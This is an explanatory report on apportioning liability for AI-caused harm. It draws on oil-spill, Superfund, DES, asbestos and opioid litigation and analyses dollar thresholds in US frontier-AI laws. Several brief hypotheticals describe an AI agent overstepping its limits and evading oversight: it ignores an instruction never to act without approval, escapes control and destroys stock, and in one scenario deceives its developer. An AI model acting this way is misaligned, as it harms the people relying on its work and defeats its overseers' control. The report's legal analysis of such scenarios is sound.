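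Halliburton's 3% share shows how far causation limits blame. Barbier called its conduct over the cement "egregious", and it had destroyed computer simulations after the accident. But he found that the unstable cement hadn't caused the blowout, because it had gone to the wrong place in the well. Halliburton therefore received no share for the cement, and its 3% was for failing to notice warning signs. An AI developer would likewise owe nothing for hiding bad test results if the flaw they revealed played no part in the accident.

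BP also avoided punitive damages under maritime law. Barbier thought its employees' conduct deserved them, but the federal appeals court for the region requires that the misconduct come from company policy or involve a senior policymaker, and neither Vidrine nor the engineer was that senior.

### Contracts that overrode the percentages

The percentages had little effect on who paid the spill's private victims, because the companies had already divided that risk by contract. Barbier's *Order and Reasons* (2012) explains that the drilling contract made Transocean responsible for pollution that began at or above the water's surface and BP responsible for pollution that began below it, whoever was careless. Holland & Knight's *A New Framework Suggested for Interpreting Maritime Indemnity Clauses* (2012) explains that BP had to cover other people's compensation claims against Transocean even if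 Transocean had been grossly negligent, but not punitive damages or fines under the Clean Water Act. Insurance Journal's *BP Fails to Shift $15 Billion of Gulf Oil Spill Costs to Transocean* (2012) noted that BP alone might have to pay the claims of fishermen and hoteliers.

A second *Order and Reasons* (2012), five days later, reached the same result for Halliburton. BP alleged that Halliburton had hidden the results of its cement tests, and the order added that fraud could void an indemnity. The 2014 findings upheld both contractors' indemnities. A deployer that had promised to indemnify a developer could try the same argument if the developer had hidden failed safety tests.

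An AI contract could draw a similar line where a request passes from the deployer's systems to the developer's. Unlike BP, however, the refrigeration deployer could not afford to keep its promise.

### When the cap on oil damages falls away

Under the Oil Pollution Act, the "responsible party", which for an offshore well is the leaseholder, owes cleanup costs and damages whether or not it was careless. People can also claim profits they lost because of damage to property or natural resources they did not own. A hotel on an oiled coast can therefore recover lost profits, and under a similar AI statute so could the shops and clinics that lost $450 million in revenue.

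The act limits a responsible party's damages, but not an offshore leaseholder's cleanup costs. The party loses the limit if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule was a proximate cause of the spill. An employee's or contractor's misconduct counts too. BP had waived the limit, but Barbier still used the case to correct one of his earlier rulings. A federal regulation required cement that would stop fluids escaping from the well. In 2012 he ruled that breaching it did not lift the limit, because the regulation amounted to a ban on spills and lifting the limit for a breach would have made proof of proximate cause almost pointless. In 2014 he decided that a breach could lift the limit. Anyone drafting a liability cap for AI would also have to choose which breaches lift the cap, since a rule that an agent must never act without authority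 would lift it in almost every case that mattered.

BP settled with the federal government and five Gulf states for $20.8 billion (Claims Journal, *BP Oil Spill Settlement Finalized, Rises to More Than $20B*, 2015). The U.S. Department of Justice describes the settlement's main components, and Fortune (2015) covers those for state and local governments.

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
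| Clean Water Act penalty | $5.5 billion |
| Damage to natural resources | $8.1 billion |
| Natural damage not yet known | Up to $700 million |
| Payments to the five states | $4.9 billion |
| Payments to local governments | Up to $1 billion |

The finding of gross negligence had exposed BP to fines of up to $18 billion, as Breslow reported in *Judge: BP Acted with "Gross Negligence" in Gulf Oil Spill* (2014). The settlement did not include BP's two earlier class settlements with private claimants. Halliburton had settled with the private claimants just before the fault ruling, so it agreed to the amount without knowing that its share of the fault would be 3%, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge finds BP E&P negligent in Macondo crude oil spill* (2014).

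### Superfund as a model for AI

Hilbert suggests Superfund as a "working model" for cases in which one company supplies the data, others train, fine-tune and deploy the model, and a user then causes harm. He describes it as making each contributor liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. The outcome for the railroads was close to that, but the usual rule is that each party owes the whole cost unless it can prove that the harm is divisible. The refrigeration developer would pay $160 million under Hilbert's description and $480 million under the usual rule.

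Superfund sites resemble AI systems in some ways. Many companies contribute to each, and their contributions mix until an outsider can't tell them apart. The party closest to the harm is often small and insolvent, while a rich supplier is less directly involved. Requiring the companies to separate their contributions makes sense because they hold the records, but ordinary tort law already requires it. The main difference under Superfund is that the government doesn't have to prove carelessness first.

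Hilbert's plan to grade each party by its intentions fits Superfund less well, because CERCLA holds owners and transporters liable whatever they intended. Intention does matter for parties that arrange for disposal. In *Burlington Northern*, which Hilbert cites for his model, the Supreme Court released Shell, the pesticide's supplier, from liability because it had not meant the pesticide to spill. The developer of a general-purpose model would make the same argument, so a statute copied from CERCLA might fail to reach the richest company in the chain.

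Superfund also covers the wrong kinds of loss for this purpose. It pays for cleanup, damage to natural resources and public health studies, but it doesn't compensate people for injuries or property damage. In the refrigeration case, a similar law might pay to collect the spoiled medicines and withdraw the agent, but the patients' $200 million in losses and the $600 million of ruined stock and equipment would remain ordinary tort claims.

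It would also be hard to list in advance who should pay. A landfill has an owner and companies that sent waste to it, whereas one AI company may be developer, host and deployer at once. Even for landfills, Congress spent about two decades correcting its list. It protected cleanup contractors in 1986, lenders in 1996 and recyclers in 1999. In 2002 it exempted companies that had sent less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid material to a priority site. An AI statute would need similar exemptions for independent safety testers, companies that only rent out computers and hobbyists who fine-tune a model for a handful of users. The limit for hobbyists would be the hardest to set, because fine-tuning has no measure like gallons or pounds that could mark a dangerous amount.

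Superfund cases are also slow. California began investigating Brown & Bryant in 1983. The first lawsuit came in 1992, the trial took six weeks in 1999, and the judge took another four years to reach a decision, which included 507 findings. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009, 26 years after the investigation began, in a dispute over a site of less than five acres. The Deepwater Horizon case moved faster, with a single accident, solvent defendants and one judge. Even so, Barbier approved the government settlement almost six years after the explosion, and ECO Magazine (2016) reported that BP would pay it over about 16 years.

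## Mass torts as precedents

A Superfund case usually starts with a known site and some record of who sent waste there. In a mass tort, where one product or practice injures thousands of people, victims may not know whose product hurt them, or they may have used dozens that could have. Courts addressed these problems in litigation over a pregnancy drug and asbestos. The later opioid cases also involved a long line of sellers between the manufacturer and the misuse.

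### When nobody knows who made the product

Until 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES) to prevent miscarriages. Many years later, some of the patients' daughters developed cancer or precancerous growths. By then most prescription records were gone, and about 200 companies had made the drug using the same formula. Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, could not show which company had made the pills her mother took.

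California had already dealt with a smaller version of this problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and a pellet from one of the guns hit him in the eye. Each hunter had to prove that the pellet wasn't his, and because neither could, both were liable for all the damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a majority of the California Supreme Court declined to extend that rule to DES, because it was quite possible that none of the five companies in the appeal had made the pills. Instead, it used sales to estimate the odds that each company had made them. If the companies in court had sold a substantial share of the DES that Sindell's mother might have taken, each would pay its market share of the damages unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making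 DES after Sindell was born.

A company's market share reflects the probability that it harmed a given victim, not how much it was to blame. Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay a victim whom it almost certainly never harmed. The majority's answer depends on there being many victims. A company that made 10% of the pills pays a tenth of the damages in each of a thousand cases instead of all the damages in a hundred, so its total is about the same.

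In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), that reasoning also led the California Supreme Court to reject joint and several liability in these cases. If some manufacturers are bankrupt or missing, the victim cannot recover their shares of the damages.

New York went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). With nearly 500 similar cases pending in the state, Chief Judge Wachtler wanted a rule that courts could apply without a new market study each time. California had spent years trying to measure local markets before settling on national figures, so he adopted a national market from the start. He admitted that the payments would not match the harm each company had caused in New York, and based liability on the risk each had created for the public at large. A company that sold DES for use in pregnancy therefore could not escape liability by proving that its pills had a distinctive shape or went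 to other pharmacies.

Washington State chose a rule more generous to victims. Its courts presume that the remaining defendants have equal shares totaling 100%, let each prove that its real share was smaller, and increase the shares of those that cannot to make up the difference.

Suppose a DES victim has $1 million of damages. Company A had 40% of the market, B had 20% and C had 10%, and the other 30% belonged to companies that no longer exist. C can prove that its pills never reached the mother's pharmacy. B can prove its market share, but A has lost its sales records.

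| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $400,000 | $200,000 | Nothing | $600,000 |
| New York | $400,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Washington | $800,000 | $200,000 | Nothing | $1,000,000 |

For California and New York, the table assumes that other evidence establishes A's share.

### Why courts rarely use market share

Rostron (2004) observes in *Beyond Market Share Liability* that courts have applied market share liability to very few products, because they insist that the products be interchangeable. In *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Ass'n, Inc* (1997), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to use the theory in the case of a child poisoned by lead paint in a house built around 1870. The paint could have been applied at any time in more than a century, during which manufacturers had entered and left the business. The pigments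 also differed in how easily the body absorbs their lead, so a company's sales were a poor guide to the harm it had done.

A closer comparison for AI is a case about criminal misuse, *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001). Stephen Fox, whose friend had shot him with a handgun that was never recovered, sued manufacturers for careless distribution. A federal jury valued his and his mother's losses at $4 million and held three companies liable for $9,000, $241,000 and $272,000, according to their shares of the national handgun market. The federal appeals court referred questions to the New York Court of Appeals, which held that the manufacturers owed Fox no duty and that market share was an unsuitable basis for dividing liability anyway. Guns differ, and each company had marketed its guns in its own way, so a company's market share did not necessarily reflect how careless it had been.

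The three conditions that matter most for AI are that the products are interchangeable, the victim cannot trace the one that did the harm, and companies with most of the market are in court. Two cases to consider are a wave of scam calls written and voiced by an AI model that investigators cannot identify, and a harmful agent running on one of many identical copies of an open-weight model that several hosting companies offer.

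| Condition | DES | Scam calls from an unknown model | Identical copies on several hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable products | Yes, one formula | No, safeguards differ | Yes, if no host altered its copy |
| No way to trace | Records lost over decades | Doubtful if developers have logs | Only if the logs are gone |
| Most of the market in court | Sindell said six or seven companies had 90% | Unlikely, since scammers can use models from anywhere | Possible if a few hosts dominate |

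The hosting example fits market-share liability best, but the doctrine would help a claimant only against the hosts, and a host that merely rented out machines may have done nothing careless. All the copies have the same known developer, and a claimant who blames the model's design can sue that developer directly.

Scam victims would first have to overcome the rule against recovering pure economic loss. If a court allowed the claim, it should not divide the damages by ordinary market share, because scammers prefer models that do what they ask. Rostron proposes proportional shares for products that are not interchangeable, and a court could apply this idea by weighting each developer's sales by how often its model helps with fraud in tests.

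| Developer | Share of general use | Scam requests its model accepts | Pays by market share | Pays by weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | $60 million | $15.8 million |
| B | 30% | 4% | $30 million | $31.6 million |
| C | 10% | 20% | $10 million | $52.6 million |

The weighted shares give developers a reason to improve their safeguards, while simple market shares make A liable for more just because it is popular. But the weights rest on tests that may not resemble what the scammers did, so a court should ask for logs before it estimates anything. DES manufacturers had no records of patients, but a developer that sells access through an API may be able to search its logs for the words of the scam. Such a developer is more like the hunters in *Summers*, who at least might have known something, and a court could reasonably require each such developer to show that the calls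 did not come from its model.

### Too many exposures

Asbestos victims often have the opposite difficulty, because they can name many companies whose products exposed them to the fibres. Charles Rutherford worked at a California naval shipyard for 40 years and died of lung cancer. A co-worker compared the asbestos dust in the engine rooms to a Texas dust storm. No doctor could say which company's fibres had started the tumour, and scientists have not settled whether a single fibre can start one.

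In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that the family of a man who died of lung cancer did not have to prove whose asbestos fibers caused it. They had to prove that he was exposed to the defendant's product and that this exposure was a substantial factor in the total amount of asbestos he inhaled, and so in his risk of cancer. *Summers v. Tice* had required defendants to disprove causation, but the court refused to require this of the asbestos companies because claimants could meet its fairly broad test without that help.

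The jury put 1.2% of the fault on Owens-Illinois, 2.5% on Rutherford, who had smoked, and the rest on other manufacturers and employers. Nearly all the other defendants had settled. After the court deducted those settlements, Owens-Illinois owed $2,160 for non-economic damages. Because California keeps joint liability for economic damages, it also owed $177,047 for those, almost two thirds of the economic loss.

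Some claimants argue that every asbestos exposure above the background level in ordinary air is a cause of the disease. In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corporation* (Texas Supreme Court, 2014), a jury had assigned 75% of the responsibility for a man's fatal cancer to Georgia-Pacific, which made a wall-joint compound containing asbestos. According to midpage's case summary, *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corp*, the family's experts relied on this theory and never estimated how much asbestos came from the compound. The family lost. Texas requires proof of an approximate dose and, where the evidence of causation is statistical, generally proof that the defendant's product more than doubled the risk. Even that proof may not be enough if exposure from another source was vastly larger.

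Suppose someone suffers a psychological breakdown after months of conversations with four companies' chatbots. The logs would record the person's exposure to each chatbot far better than anyone could measure a worker's exposure to asbestos in a shipyard, but there is no established relation between hours of conversation and risk. Under the California approach, a jury could infer from the content of the conversations that two of the four chatbots contributed substantially. Under the Texas approach, the claimant would need studies that may not exist.

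### When the main defendants go bankrupt

Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and dozens of others followed. Claimants then turned to companies with weaker links to the disease. RAND Corporation researchers reported in 2005 that a typical claimant sued about 20 companies in the early 1980s and 60 to 70 by the mid-1990s, and that more than 8,400 companies had been defendants. In *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Any Exposure Causation in Asbestos Litigation*, the defence lawyers Lasker and Faulk (2014) call the later targets "non-bankrupt secondary asbestos defendants" and present Texas's causation rules as a needed restraint on such suits. Juries gave these companies small shares of responsibility. In a case that reached the California Court of Appeal (2015), one supplier's share was 5% and another's 3%, which came to $58,750 and $35,250 of the $1.175 million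 in non-economic damages.

If an AI developer went bankrupt after an accident, its hosts, data suppliers and safety testers could expect the same attention.

Section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code, which Congress enacted in 1994, sets out a procedure for asbestos claims modelled on the Manville bankruptcy. The company puts money and shares into a trust, and the court orders all present and future claimants to claim from the trust instead of the company. At least 75% of the claimants who vote must approve, and the court appoints someone to represent people who are not yet ill. The order can also protect the company's insurers and some affiliates.

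Asbestos bankruptcy trusts pay victims without a jury assigning each company a percentage of responsibility. A trust lists a value for each disease and pays a fraction of it, low enough to leave money for people who fall ill later. In 2012 the Manville trust set that fraction at 5.1%, so a mesothelioma claim listed at $350,000 paid $17,850. A victim can collect from several trusts and also sue the companies that remain solvent.

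This arrangement gives claimants' lawyers a reason to blame one company in court and others in the trust applications. In 2014, the judge in the bankruptcy of Garlock, a gasket maker, examined 15 earlier cases and found that evidence of exposure to other companies' products had been withheld in every one. The claimants' representatives had valued Garlock's liability at more than $1 billion, based largely on past settlements, but the judge put it at $125 million. Settlements show what a company paid to avoid trials, which may be a poor measure of its share of the harm.

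### The pharmacies in the opioid cases

Prescription opioids passed from manufacturers to distributors to pharmacies and then to patients, some of whom became addicted or sold the pills. As with the hijackers and the unlocked doors discussed earlier, this misuse was not an automatic defence, because federal law already required distributors and pharmacists to watch for it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer or host that can see suspicious requests as they arrive, although no general federal statute requires it to look for them.

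Governments brought most of the cases and relied on public nuisance, the claim that California has now made against OpenAI. They mainly wanted money for treatment and prevention programmes to repair the damage, which lawyers call abatement. In November 2021 a federal jury in Ohio found that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had contributed to a public nuisance in Lake and Trumbull counties. Judge Dan Polster then decided the remedy himself. The counties' lawyers had put the cost at about $3.3 billion, but Polster approved a smaller 15-year programme costing nearly $2 billion. He held the three chains responsible for one third of that, or $650.6 million.

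Within that third, the three chains were jointly and severally liable, but none had to cover the share of a bankrupt manufacturer such as Purdue Pharma, so the counties bore that risk. The method could suit an AI supply chain, since a court may find it easier to divide a loss among developers, deployers and users as groups than among twenty companies. But one third is a round number that nobody could check. A third of the $640 million in the refrigeration case is $213 million, well above the developer's $160 million share.

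A trial judge in Oklahoma ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for a year of programmes to address the opioid crisis. The company had sold only about 3% of the state's prescription opioids, but the judge did not reduce the award to account for the rest of the industry. Oklahoma's highest court overturned the award in 2021.

The Ohio award was also overturned, after the Ohio Supreme Court held in December 2024 that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims based on the sale of a product, even when the government seeks abatement rather than compensation. If AI agents count as products, Ohio's counties probably cannot bring such claims over their sale. The ruling interprets only Ohio's statute, however, and California's courts have let local governments sue lead paint companies for public nuisance without showing whose paint was in which house, the requirement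 that had defeated the child in *Skipworth*. The trial judge in the California case ordered an abatement fund of $1.15 billion. After an appeals court narrowed the order, ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams settled in 2019 for $305 million, each paying a third.

### How bargaining set the shares

Judges and juries never assigned most opioid defendants a percentage of responsibility. More than 3,000 of the federal cases went to Polster through multidistrict litigation, the procedure that also gathered the MOVEit suits. A panel of judges can send federal cases with common facts to a single judge for pretrial stages. Each case is supposed to return to its original court if unresolved, but few do. The judge usually picks a handful for early trials, called bellwethers, and both sides use the results to estimate what the rest are worth.

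Polster told the lawyers at the outset that he wanted to solve the crisis rather than spend years on litigation. In 2019 he approved an unusual class of all the country's cities and counties, formed only to negotiate. An appeals court rejected it in 2020, so the companies had to find another way to bind thousands of local governments. They negotiated with state attorneys general and made part of the settlement money depend on how many local governments gave up their claims.

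| Company | Most it agreed to pay governments |
|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (distributors) | $21 billion over 18 years |
| Johnson & Johnson (manufacturer) | $5 billion over up to nine years |
| Walgreens | $5.7 billion |
| CVS | $5 billion |
| Walmart | $3.1 billion |

The three opioid distributors divided their $21 billion settlement by contract, with McKesson taking 38.1%, AmerisourceBergen 31.0% and Cardinal Health 30.9%. Each owed only its own share. No court determined these percentages, and they did not have to reflect fault, since a company may also pay to avoid the uncertainty of litigation or because it can afford to.

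The pharmacy cases show how much a settlement can differ from a court award. Lake and Trumbull counties have about 435,000 residents, so Polster's award was worth about $1,500 per resident. The same three chains' national settlements total $13.8 billion, or about $42 per American. The two counties had suffered badly, so other places might have won less in court. The settlements also reflected the risk that the award would be overturned on appeal, as it later was.

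AI companies may soon face mass tort proceedings like these. Hilbert counts about 10,000 individual injury cases and nearly 800 school district cases in the social media litigation. The Los Angeles verdict that split responsibility 70 to 30 between Meta and YouTube was a bellwether. The companies can use that split as a starting point for dividing a national settlement, but they are not obliged to.

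### The limit on buying peace through a bankruptcy

Companies that settle want to end every claim, including those of people who reject the deal. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, tried to arrange this for its owners, the Sackler family, who had withdrawn about $11 billion from the company in the years before it went bankrupt in 2019. The Sacklers offered to contribute up to $6 billion to its reorganisation plan if the court barred all opioid suits against them, though they were not bankrupt themselves.

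In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Bankruptcy Code does not allow a plan to extinguish claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. The majority noted that Congress had written an exception, section 524(g), for asbestos alone. The dissenters feared that without the release the Sacklers would keep their money and most victims would get nothing. The parties instead negotiated a larger deal, worth about $7.4 billion including Purdue's own contribution, that releases the family only from the claims of those who agree. A bankruptcy judge approved it in November 2025.

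Under a plan like the Sacklers' first one, the refrigeration developer could have offered money to the bankrupt deployer's creditors in return for a court order ending every suit against the developer itself. Patients who refused would now keep their claims, so the developer would have to persuade them to settle, and the amount needed would depend on where they live. The developer owes $160 million under several liability and $480 million under joint and several liability. If half the losses fell in states with each rule, and the money of the two weaker companies were spread evenly, it would owe $320 million. A judge handling all the federal cases would have to apply the different states' laws, and the lawyers would probably start bargaining from a figure like that, discounted for the chance that the developer wins.

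## Whether dollar thresholds for aggregate harm can be applied coherently

In the opioid and oil spill cases, a total emerged only after years of evidence and bargaining. Frontier-AI laws and bills instead set a total in advance, usually $1 billion, and use it to test whether a duty, a liability or an immunity applies. They differ on which losses count toward that total and how far apart in time or place those losses can be.

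### The definitions side by side

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a threshold of $500 million. SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted a year later, set one of $1 billion. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the two texts in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the wording is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins'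 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the Illinois law, SB 315, defines catastrophic risk consistently with the other two.

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses the sum quite differently from the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, offers to state legislatures.

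| Text | Sum | Deaths or injuries | Type of loss | Causal link | Which losses add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | "Mass casualties", with no number | "Damage", undefined | Model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, one attack or a series; otherwise no stated limit |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, and SB 315 | More than $1 billion | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people | Damage to or loss of property, tangible or intangible, but not lost share value | Developer's activities "materially contribute" | A single incident |
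| SB 3444 (as introduced) | At least $1 billion | Death of or serious injury to 100 or more people | "Damages to rights in property" | Model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | No stated limit |
| ARCH Act (model bill) | More than $1 billion | 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness in 500 people | Damage to property; serious disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, whatever the sum | An AI model caused the harm | Any twelve-month period |

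The three enacted laws require more than a large loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or one of a few listed crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The refrigeration shutdown meets this condition most easily in the variant where the agent ignores an instruction never to act without approval. Under SB 3444, any conduct without meaningful human intervention qualifies if it would be a crime for a human, including a crime of negligence.

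The wording of SB 53's harm thresholds was settled late in drafting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, gives a casualty figure of 100 people and a sum of $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The losses could come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, the casualty figure had fallen to 50, the word "money" had been removed, and the losses had to come from "a single incident". The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists a new exclusion for lost share value among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

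That exclusion is sensible because a company's shares fall partly when investors expect it to pay damages, so counting both would count the same loss twice. Removing "money" matters much more, as the refrigeration figures below show.

### What happens when the total crosses the line

In the enacted laws, the sum mainly describes harm that has not yet happened. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the $1 billion figure helps define which risks the framework must cover. Whether a company has this duty depends on its revenue and the computing power used to develop its models, not on this figure.

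A forecast can be useful despite a large error. If a developer thinks a failure of its agents might cost from $300 million to $3 billion, it should plan for one. If the real cost would have been $700 million, below the threshold, the developer has wasted some staff time. The casualty figure will often determine whether the harm qualifies anyway. The refrigeration patients' injuries come to $200 million, so more than 50 people were hurt unless the average injury cost at least $4 million, though not every injury would be serious.

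SB 1047 used its $500 million threshold in much the same way, to describe the harm developers had to take reasonable care to prevent. Some press coverage misread it as the point at which developers would become liable.

The enacted laws also use the sum to help decide which accidents developers must report. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) lists the four kinds of incident, which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control that kills or injures somebody. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also covered a loss of control that only damaged property, but the final law does not. If an agent escapes control and ruins $1.1 billion of stock without hurting anyone, the developer must therefore report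 it, but if the loss is $900 million, it seems the developer need not, unless the agent also deceived it.

Three days after the shutdown, nobody would know whether the refrigeration losses exceeded the dollar threshold. A developer that wrongly guessed they did not would face a small penalty, at most $1 million for a first violation. But the state may learn of a very large accident weeks late, when earlier notice could have allowed it to help prevent the same model from failing elsewhere.

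Under the ARCH Act, a frontier developer is liable without proof of fault for harm above $1 billion, while victims of smaller harms have only ordinary tort law. SB 3444 instead limits liability for "critical" harms, which are those that reach $1 billion or 100 deaths or serious injuries. A developer that has published the required safety protocol and transparency report, and has followed the protocol, "shall not be held liable for critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions but was careless could therefore owe damages for 99 deaths and nothing for 100.

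Suppose an accident damages only property, the claimants are blameless, and one careless developer bears 20% of the responsibility in a state with several liability. The table shows how much an error matters under each rule in that case. Its last column adds a cap on what the developer can owe, a rule that none of these texts contains.

| Total loss | Ordinary tort law | Strict liability above $1 billion | Immunity from $1 billion | Cap of $200 million |
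|---|---|---|---|---|
| $990 million | $198 million | $198 million | $198 million | $198 million |
| $1.01 billion | $202 million | $1.01 billion | Nothing | $200 million |
| $2 billion | $400 million | $2 billion | Nothing | $200 million |

An extra $20 million of harm raises the developer's liability by $812 million under the strict liability rule and lowers it by $198 million under the immunity. With a cap, liability stops rising once it reaches the cap, but more harm never reduces it.

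An immunity also reverses the usual roles in court, since the developer would argue that the loss was larger and the victims would argue that it was smaller. It can also give the developer a reason to let an accident grow. A developer whose agents have already destroyed $900 million of property owes $180 million if it stops them and nothing if the loss reaches $1 billion. Deliberately waiting would be reckless and would forfeit the immunity, but a court might struggle to distinguish deliberate delay from a clumsy response.

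### Five totals for one accident

The refrigeration accident has a different size under each way of counting.

| What is counted | Total | Reaches $500 million? | Exceeds $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | $600 million | Yes | No |
| Lost money and property, without the injuries | $1.05 billion | Yes | Yes |
| All losses | $1.25 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Losses recoverable in US tort law | $800 million | Yes | No |
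| Developer's share under several liability | $160 million | No | No |

Under the narrowest natural reading of SB 53, the damage is $600 million, the value of the spoiled stock and ruined equipment. But the law defines property as "tangible or intangible", and a shop's contractual right to a delivery is arguably intangible property. If more than $400 million of the shops' and clinics' $450 million in losses counts, the total exceeds $1 billion. The tort rule against recovering pure economic loss supports the lower figure. But that rule limits who can sue, and a legislature planning for disasters might care about losses that nobody can recover.

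Uncertainty remains even if the threshold includes money. HB 3506, an earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly, used the phrase "rights in money or property", as SB 53 once did. A shop has a right to money that a customer owes it, but probably not to a sale it hoped to make. Lost revenue also overstates the loss, because a shop doesn't have to pay for goods that never arrive. If 30% of the $450 million would have been profit, the shops and clinics lost $135 million, and the total for money and property falls from $1.05 billion to $735 million.

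Even the $600 million figure depends on which prices are used. Spoiled insulin is worth more at pharmacy prices than at factory prices. Courts have established rules for choosing between them when awarding damages, but none of the AI texts includes such a rule.

SB 3444 refers to "damages", which usually means money that a court awards. If it means that here, a court would have to work out what the victims could win before deciding whether the developer is immune from their claims. If "rights in property" instead includes the shops' contracts, the total is $1.05 billion and the developer is immune, provided it meets the bill's other conditions. Losses that the shops and clinics cannot sue the developer for would then block claims by patients and food companies that could otherwise sue it. Those victims would receive $160 million from the deployer and the warehouse company, compared with $640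 million under joint and several liability and $320 million under several liability.

Counting only property damage fits cyberattacks especially badly, although they are among the few kinds of conduct the enacted laws list. Much of the estimated $5.4 billion cost of the CrowdStrike outage came from interrupted business, and the computers worked again once technicians restored them. If an AI model deliberately caused the same disruption, the property damage might be much less than $1 billion, unless courts count unusable data or the cost of repairing systems.

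### Before or after fault is divided

The test in the enacted laws is whether a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to more than $1 billion of damage, which is a looser link than but-for causation. The $1 billion is the total damage, before any division of fault. The RAISE Act preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else "may be responsible" for the harm. That argument could help the developer in a lawsuit, but it doesn't reduce the damage counted toward the threshold.

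A planning duty should apply its dollar threshold to the total harm, before responsibility is apportioned, because a jury sets each party's percentage only after an accident. If the threshold applied to the developer's own share, a developer with 20% of the responsibility would reach $1 billion only when the recoverable loss reached $5 billion. Developers could also argue that they had less to plan for because their customers were careless.

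Unlike a threshold for aggregate harm, a cap on liability limits what one company pays. It should apply after the court has worked out what that company owes, including any share it must cover for others.

Counting harm before apportioning it still leaves open which losses the model caused. Suppose criminals use a model in an attack that would have done $2 billion of damage without it, and the model adds $300 million. A sensible approach, following the rule for divisible harm, is that a loss should count in full if the model was a but-for cause of it, however many other causes there were, and should not count if it would have happened anyway. The attack would then count as $300 million rather than the full $2.3 billion. The refrigeration stock counts in full, because a properly working agent would have kept it cold.

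The ARCH Act counts deaths and injuries over twelve months together only if they come from models that a single developer made or controls, but its clause on property damage has no such limit. Read literally, that clause could make ten developers strictly liable if their models each caused $110 million of property damage in the same year. A court would probably avoid that result because the opening words refer to harm caused by "an AI model", but the drafters could remove the doubt by repeating the single-developer condition in the property clause.

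Modified copies raise a similar problem. SB 1047 included harm from unmodified copies of a model and from many fine-tuned ones. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the state senate considered in May, does not treat a model's original trainer as the "frontier developer" of a version that an unaffiliated company has modified. If a thousand companies each fine-tuned an open-weight model and their copies all failed in the same way, the losses could have been counted together under SB 1047, but the amendment might not require anyone to count them.

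### One incident or thousands

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all limit the total to harm from "a single incident", but none of them defines an incident. If the refrigeration agent shut down 400 warehouses, the accident could count as either one incident with $600 million in property damage or 400 incidents with $1.5 million each.

Insurance lawyers have argued for decades over whether related losses count as one event or several, because policies usually set their limits per "occurrence". The most expensive dispute followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Larry Silverstein's companies had leased the World Trade Center that July and arranged about $3.5 billion of insurance per occurrence. Two planes hit the towers about 17 minutes apart. Silverstein argued that the attacks were two occurrences, which would have doubled the limit, and the insurers argued that they were one.

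Whether the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center counted as one occurrence or two depended on each insurer's wording. Some insurers had agreed to a form that combined all losses from "one cause" or "one series of similar causes". A federal appeals court held in 2003 that the attacks were a single occurrence under this form. Another form did not define "occurrence", and the court thought a jury could reasonably decide either way. In 2004 a jury found two occurrences under the policies of nine insurers, which raised the most they could owe together from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion.

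When the wording is undefined, courts may count even closely related accidents separately. In *Arthur A. Johnson Corp. v. Indemnity Insurance Co.* (1959), one rainstorm brought down two walls less than an hour apart, and New York's highest court counted two accidents. In *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007), the company argued that thousands of asbestos claims were one occurrence because all came from its failure to warn about insulation on its turbines. The court counted each person's exposure separately, after asking whether the events were close in time and place and belonged to one unbroken chain of causes. Many other American courts look only for a common cause and would be more likely to find one occurrence.

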